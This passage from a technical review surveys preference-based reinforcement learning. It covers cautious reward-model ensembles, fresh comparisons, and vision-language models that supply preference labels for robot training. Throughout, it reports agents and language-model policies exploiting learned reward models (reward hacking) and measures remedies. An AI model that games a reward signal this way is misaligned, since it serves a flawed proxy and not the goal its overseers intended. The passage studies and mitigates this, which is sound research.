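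RUNE rewards disagreement among its reward models instead of penalizing it, which makes sense while the teacher can still resolve the disagreement with more comparisons. After the last comparison, the teacher can no longer correct the models' mistakes, so penalizing disagreement becomes more sensible.

Some theoretical results support using pessimistic reward estimates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, which shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism can beat picking the highest-scoring of several candidates, but only in a deliberately simplified setting.

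An ensemble is cautious only to the extent that its models disagree. Bakshi and Bose found that this disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same answers share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that the uncertainty of a language-model ensemble was only weakly related to its errors. It also cites experiments from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) in which cautious ensembles substantially reduced exploitation, particularly when the answers were noisy.

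Bakshi and Bose tried a cautious ensemble that subtracts one standard deviation from the average prediction. They also tried a calibrated rule in which someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans, and the planner searches more gently the less the reward model agrees with this ranking. The table shows true returns.

| Task (source of answers) | Imitating policy | Hard search | Hard search, cautious ensemble | Calibrated rule |
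|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (crowd) | 412 | 262 | 295 | 357 |
| Hopper (crowd) | 502 | 356 | 374 | 539 |
| Drawer (500 synthetic) | 898 | 504 | 801 | 840 |
| Drawer (300 human) | 898 | 216 | 261 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate (500 synthetic) | 1,111 | 436 | 406 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble helped a lot on only one task. The calibrated rule avoided the worst losses, but it beat the imitating policy only on the hopper. With the human answers about the drawer, it avoided disaster by not searching. These rankings also came from the true reward, whereas a person's rankings can't reveal a bias that the reward model learned from the same person. When the author who had supplied the 300 answers ranked the plans, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author ranked them.

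*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively offline made reward exploitation worse when training continued online.

### Fresh comparisons and their cost

New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour correct the reward model where the agent is exploiting it. Bakshi and Bose took half of their 500 comparisons from the planner's own runs, and hard search on the drawer task then scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, about what hard search achieved with 2,000 comparisons from the fixed dataset. Choosing comparisons this way can therefore reduce the number of labels needed as well as prevent exploitation.

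Updating the reward model with new comparisons doesn't always work. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues compared 10 new runs by the latest agent with each other and with the old data, then updated the reward model and the agent. The reward model still predicted well, but the agent still did badly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a partial benefit in small language models with synthetic answers. Exploitation decreased over four rounds but never disappeared, and the gains shrank after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

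Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from its original version in every round. Policies that had already exploited a reward model were hard to recover, even with a better reward model. The Atari agents did recover without restarting, so the need to restart may depend on the type of agent. If robots also need it, a late correction would require a new training run as well as more answers.

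Keeping a teacher involved conflicts with the aim of needing fewer labels. Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule required roughly nine hours of answering for one agent in one game, and more than eight of those hours fell in the main phase of training. The frozen-reward experiment suggests that the next agent may need a teacher again, so this work can recur with every training run.

More labels also bring diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain in language models grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by only 41%. Their theory assumes someone chooses the pairs before seeing any answers, so comparisons aimed at the agent's current mistakes could do better.

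To save labels, many systems with small budgets stop collecting them before training ends. Metcalf and colleagues' simulated walkers, for example, spent more than half of their training on a frozen reward model. Saving some of the comparisons for that later stage would require no extra labels, but a teacher would have to remain available until training ended.

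## Replacing human answers with those of other models

All the remedies so far need a person to answer questions, and usually to start again for each new task. Teaching a robot a thousand tasks, with 10,000 comparisons for each, would take one person more than five years of full-time labelling. The person can't answer all the questions in advance, because a reward model that stops getting new answers becomes easier to exploit.

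A vision-language model can answer the questions instead. A person writes a sentence describing the goal, and the model picks which of two images is closer to it. The rest of the training loop can stay the same.

Developers of language models had already replaced some human answers with a model's, and on a larger scale. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a language model compares pairs of responses against written principles, and the method combines its labels with human ones to fine-tune a chatbot. Text is easier to label than robot behaviour in one respect, because the labelling model receives the whole response, while a camera image leaves out much of what a robot is doing. Motif, a 2023 method, used a language model to compare text descriptions of situations in the game NetHack, but robotics tasks can involve objects such as folded cloth or tangled rope,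 which are hard to describe accurately in words.

### From a sentence and two images to a reward

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, removed the human teacher from PEBBLE. Their program works as follows:

1. A person writes the goal, for example "to open the drawer".
2. The agent acts, and the program stores an image of each step.
3. At regular intervals the program draws random pairs of stored images. On the Meta-World tasks it drew 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
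4. For each pair, it asks the vision-language model to describe both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
5. It sends this description back and asks for a label, which is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the model is unsure or finds no difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1.
6. The reward model, which takes in one image at a time, trains on the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The program then relabels the replay buffer.

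Each clip is a single image, so its summed reward is the reward for that image. If the reward model gives 0.8 to a half-open drawer and 0.1 to a closed one, the predicted chance of preferring the half-open drawer is 1 / [1 + exp(−0.7)], or 67%. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no prediction can exceed 88%.

Merging steps 4 and 5 into a single question lowered performance on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

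In 2024, RL-VLM-F took its preference labels from Gemini Pro for six tasks and from GPT-4V for a seventh. It matched or beat a perfect synthetic teacher on every task except folding a cloth. It beat the teacher at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the teacher follows the benchmark's reward, which also encourages the robot to grasp the cube, an unnecessary step. The setup of the robot-arm tasks helped, however. The gripper started near the object, the camera pointed at it, and the simulator made the arm invisible so that it couldn't interfere with the labelling. These tasks also used up to 20,000 comparisons each.

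*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reran the method in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and only about 730 comparisons per run. The robot opened a drawer in 92% of attempts but closed a door in only 39% and pressed a button in 28%. An oracle baseline reached 86%, 100% and 88% on the same tasks. The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning, so current models could do better.

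### Comparisons or scores

Wang and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking the model to score each image, with 1 meaning that the goal was fully achieved. This did worse than comparisons on every task. On the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere, which gave the agent nothing to learn from. A comparison between two images can still show which has the drawer a centimetre further out.

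Another experiment used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Its similarity scores worked as rewards for balancing a pole but not for solving the harder tasks.

Later work is more favourable to scores. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings use the labelling model more effectively than comparisons do. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score whole attempts in simulation. Agents learned almost as well from a five-level progress score as from the true reward, but much less well from a learned success-or-failure verdict. The choice of scale may therefore matter more than the choice between scores and comparisons, since a scale that puts nearly all early behaviour at zero is bound to fail.

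*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Klissarov and colleagues that compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. Learning a reward model from the language models' preferences worked best, although the rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

### Ranking several images at once

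People find long rankings tiring, but a vision-language model can rank several images in one query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* asks for rankings of three, four or five images and trains the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The teacher picks the best of all K images, then the best of those left, and so on. If r₁ is the reward for the top image and r_K the reward for the bottom one, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, for k from 1 to K, of

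exp(r_k) / [exp(r_k) + exp(r_k+1) + … + exp(r_K)]

Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The chance that the first image ranks first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The chance that the second then beats the third is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 49%. With two images, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs and train on each pair with the Bradley–Terry model. Three images give three pairs and five give ten, though the pairs overlap, as they do when people do the ranking. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites theory that favours keeping the ranking whole and a 2025 study in which splitting it worked better in practice.

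The table shows final success rates averaged over five runs, with four pairs or rankings per round of training.

| Training method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, 3 / 4 / 5 images | 74 / 86 / 81% | 40 / 48 / 54% | 22 / 41 / 26% |
| Bradley–Terry on split rankings, 3 / 4 / 5 images | 83 / 84 / 89% | 44 / 52 / 47% | 36 / 45 / 7% |
| Bradley–Terry on pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
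| RL-VLM-F, two queries per pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Plackett–Luce outperformed the other preference methods only on the door task, and ordinary pairs did best on the drawer task. The researchers compared the two formulas at each ranking length on each task. Only one of the nine differences looked significant (26% against 7% on the button task), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the nine tests. Judging the ranking methods by their best length on each task would also be unfair, because the pairwise methods had only one length.

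The choice of images may matter more than the formula. In a smaller test on the drawer, with one ranking of three images per round, success averaged 27% when the images were random and 93% when they came from different stages of the task. That test had only three runs per setting, but the gap is far larger than any difference between the formulas.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a better teacher

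Large vision-language models are slow and cost money to query. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose ROVED in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. It uses a small, fast model for most comparisons and leaves the rest to an expensive teacher, called the oracle, which can be a person or a large model.

The small model converts an image and the goal sentence into two vectors and measures how closely their directions match. ROVED adds up this similarity over the images in each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a query to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

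These labels are often wrong, so ROVED sorts them with RIME's two thresholds. RIME would discard the doubtful labels between the thresholds, but ROVED sends some of those pairs to the oracle, up to 32 in each batch of 128. The oracle's answers also train extra layers on top of the small model, which improves later labels. These layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this second task, success rose at first and then fell as the agent's behaviour changed.

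Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks. On most, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers. It needed 64% fewer for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping and 80% fewer for opening a drawer, so the 80% in the paper's abstract is the best single result. When Gemini was the oracle, the reduction was 50%. After learning to open a door, the adapted model needed 2,500 oracle answers for the drawer, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000, though learning the door task had also required oracle answers.

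The small model was useless on its own, and asking the oracle random questions worked less well than asking it uncertain ones. But ROVED can detect a wrong label only if the reward model predicts a different one, and the reward model is trained mostly on the small model's labels. If both models overrate images in which the gripper is only near the handle, ROVED treats the label as reliable and may never send the pair to the oracle.

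### How often the answers are right

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models picked the correct image from a pair, with 100 pairs for each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, was right 70% of the time on passing a glass of water and 91% on balancing a pole. Several smaller models were close to 50% on most tasks, about the rate expected from guessing.

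Müller and Kudenko tested two small open models and found accuracies from 48% (opening a drawer) to 75% (opening a microwave). Accuracy here means agreement with a simulator's measure of progress, and Metcalf and colleagues' walking experiments showed that people don't always agree with such measures.

Accuracy depends heavily on how different the two images are. Wang and colleagues found that errors became rarer as the gap in progress widened. *PRIMT* (2025), which measured accuracy against human experts' labels, found a similar trend as the visual differences between clips grew. The labelling model is therefore least reliable on close pairs, which can be the ones that matter, as they were for Bakshi and Bose's planner.

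A single image can't show speed or direction, or whether a robot is halfway through a backflip or falling on its head. Chen and colleagues still used single images because they considered models' judgements of video less reliable in complex scenes. They illustrated the problem with an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. A reward based on single images would have to rise with every step, but after a full lap the image is the same as at the start, so its reward must be the same too. They therefore trained a second network to compare the current image with an earlier one and reward progress between them. With both networks, average success on four Minecraft tasks was 76%, against 45% for RL-VLM-F, in three runs per task.

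*Robometer*, the robot reward model discussed earlier, offers some evidence that video helps. GPT-5 mini compared the last frames of real robots' attempts and ranked their quality correctly 55.5% of the time. Robometer compared whole videos and was right 82.5% of the time. But it had also trained on a million robot and human recordings, so the difference can't be attributed to video alone.

*RoboReward* tested 22 models as judges of whole videos, using 2,831 attempts by real robots. Each model scored progress from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, but the errors varied widely between sets of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.4 points on one set and 1.5 on another.

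Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm with rewards from three sources. Before training, the arm succeeded in 5% of attempts to move a toy monkey and 10% of attempts to open a drawer.

| Source of rewards | Move toy monkey | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, a model trained for this purpose | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. But the person is clearly ahead of the off-the-shelf model, even though that model was built for robotics. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

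### Errors that repeat

Collecting more answers from a labelling model can make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes the model repeats. A label with a 20% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so if the mistakes were random, 20,000 labels could carry more than 5,000 bits, five times what a perfect human teacher could supply in 1,000 comparisons.

One of Müller and Kudenko's models picked the second image in 81 to 94% of its answers on each Meta-World task, although they had shown it every pair in both orders. Shuffling the order limits the harm from this bias. A model that always picked the second image would then be right half the time, so its labels would be useless but wouldn't favour any particular behaviour. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers would remove many of these errors, but would take twice as many queries.

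Mistakes about what an image shows are worse, since they can recur every time the same thing appears. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling a plough with taut chains. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered, on all three attempts, that the chains hung slack. A robot learning to pull a load would need a teacher that could tell whether the chain was taut. Elorian chose its examples to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but they do show that asking again or taking a vote among leading models won't always help.

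Broader tests also find that vision is a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models answered 96 to 98% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only about 86% correctly every time across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) included tasks such as counting connected shapes, on which GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1%. OpenAI has released stronger models since. These tests are only indirect evidence about labelling, because none of them covers preferences between robot clips and most of their questions are harder than judging whether a drawer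 is open.

Such errors can make the agent worse than it would be without the labels. Müller and Kudenko gave agents a reward for success and added the reward learned by RL-VLM-F from a small model's labels. On three of five tasks, the agents could settle on poorer behaviour because of labelling errors. Their remedy is to use the learned reward only as a hint. If Φ(s) is the learned score for a state, the agent gets an extra

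γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

at each step. With γ = 1, moving from a state scored 0.2 to one scored 0.7 earns 0.5, and moving back costs 0.5, so the agent can't profit by going round in circles. The extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, provided that Φ is zero where an episode ends. Agents learned the task even when every label was wrong. However, this requires a trustworthy signal of success, which is often what is missing in the first place.

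### More answers and better answers

A labelling model can supply many more answers than a person, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good. The instruction "Open the drawer" doesn't specify whether the robot may yank the drawer or scratch the handle, so the labels depend on how the model fills in such details. If the result differs from what the person wanted, training on 20,000 labels will reinforce the wrong preference more than training on 200 would.

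The person can add detail to the instructions, but that brings back some of the work of designing a reward. For its button task, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* told the model to rank images by how much of the button's shaft was exposed, and to consider fingertip position only in a tie. These instructions are close to a hand-written reward function in English. The researchers also had to try several tasks and camera positions before finding ones that worked, and scenes that involved grasping were especially difficult.

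A model also doesn't help much when the behaviour is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues state that their method is for tasks where images show how well the agent is doing. An image may not show whether a robot has tightened a bolt enough, and a model's label would then be a guess, just as a person's would. When people can't reliably assess the work themselves, as with a long plan whose flaws appear only months later, they also can't easily check whether the model's thousands of labels are any good.
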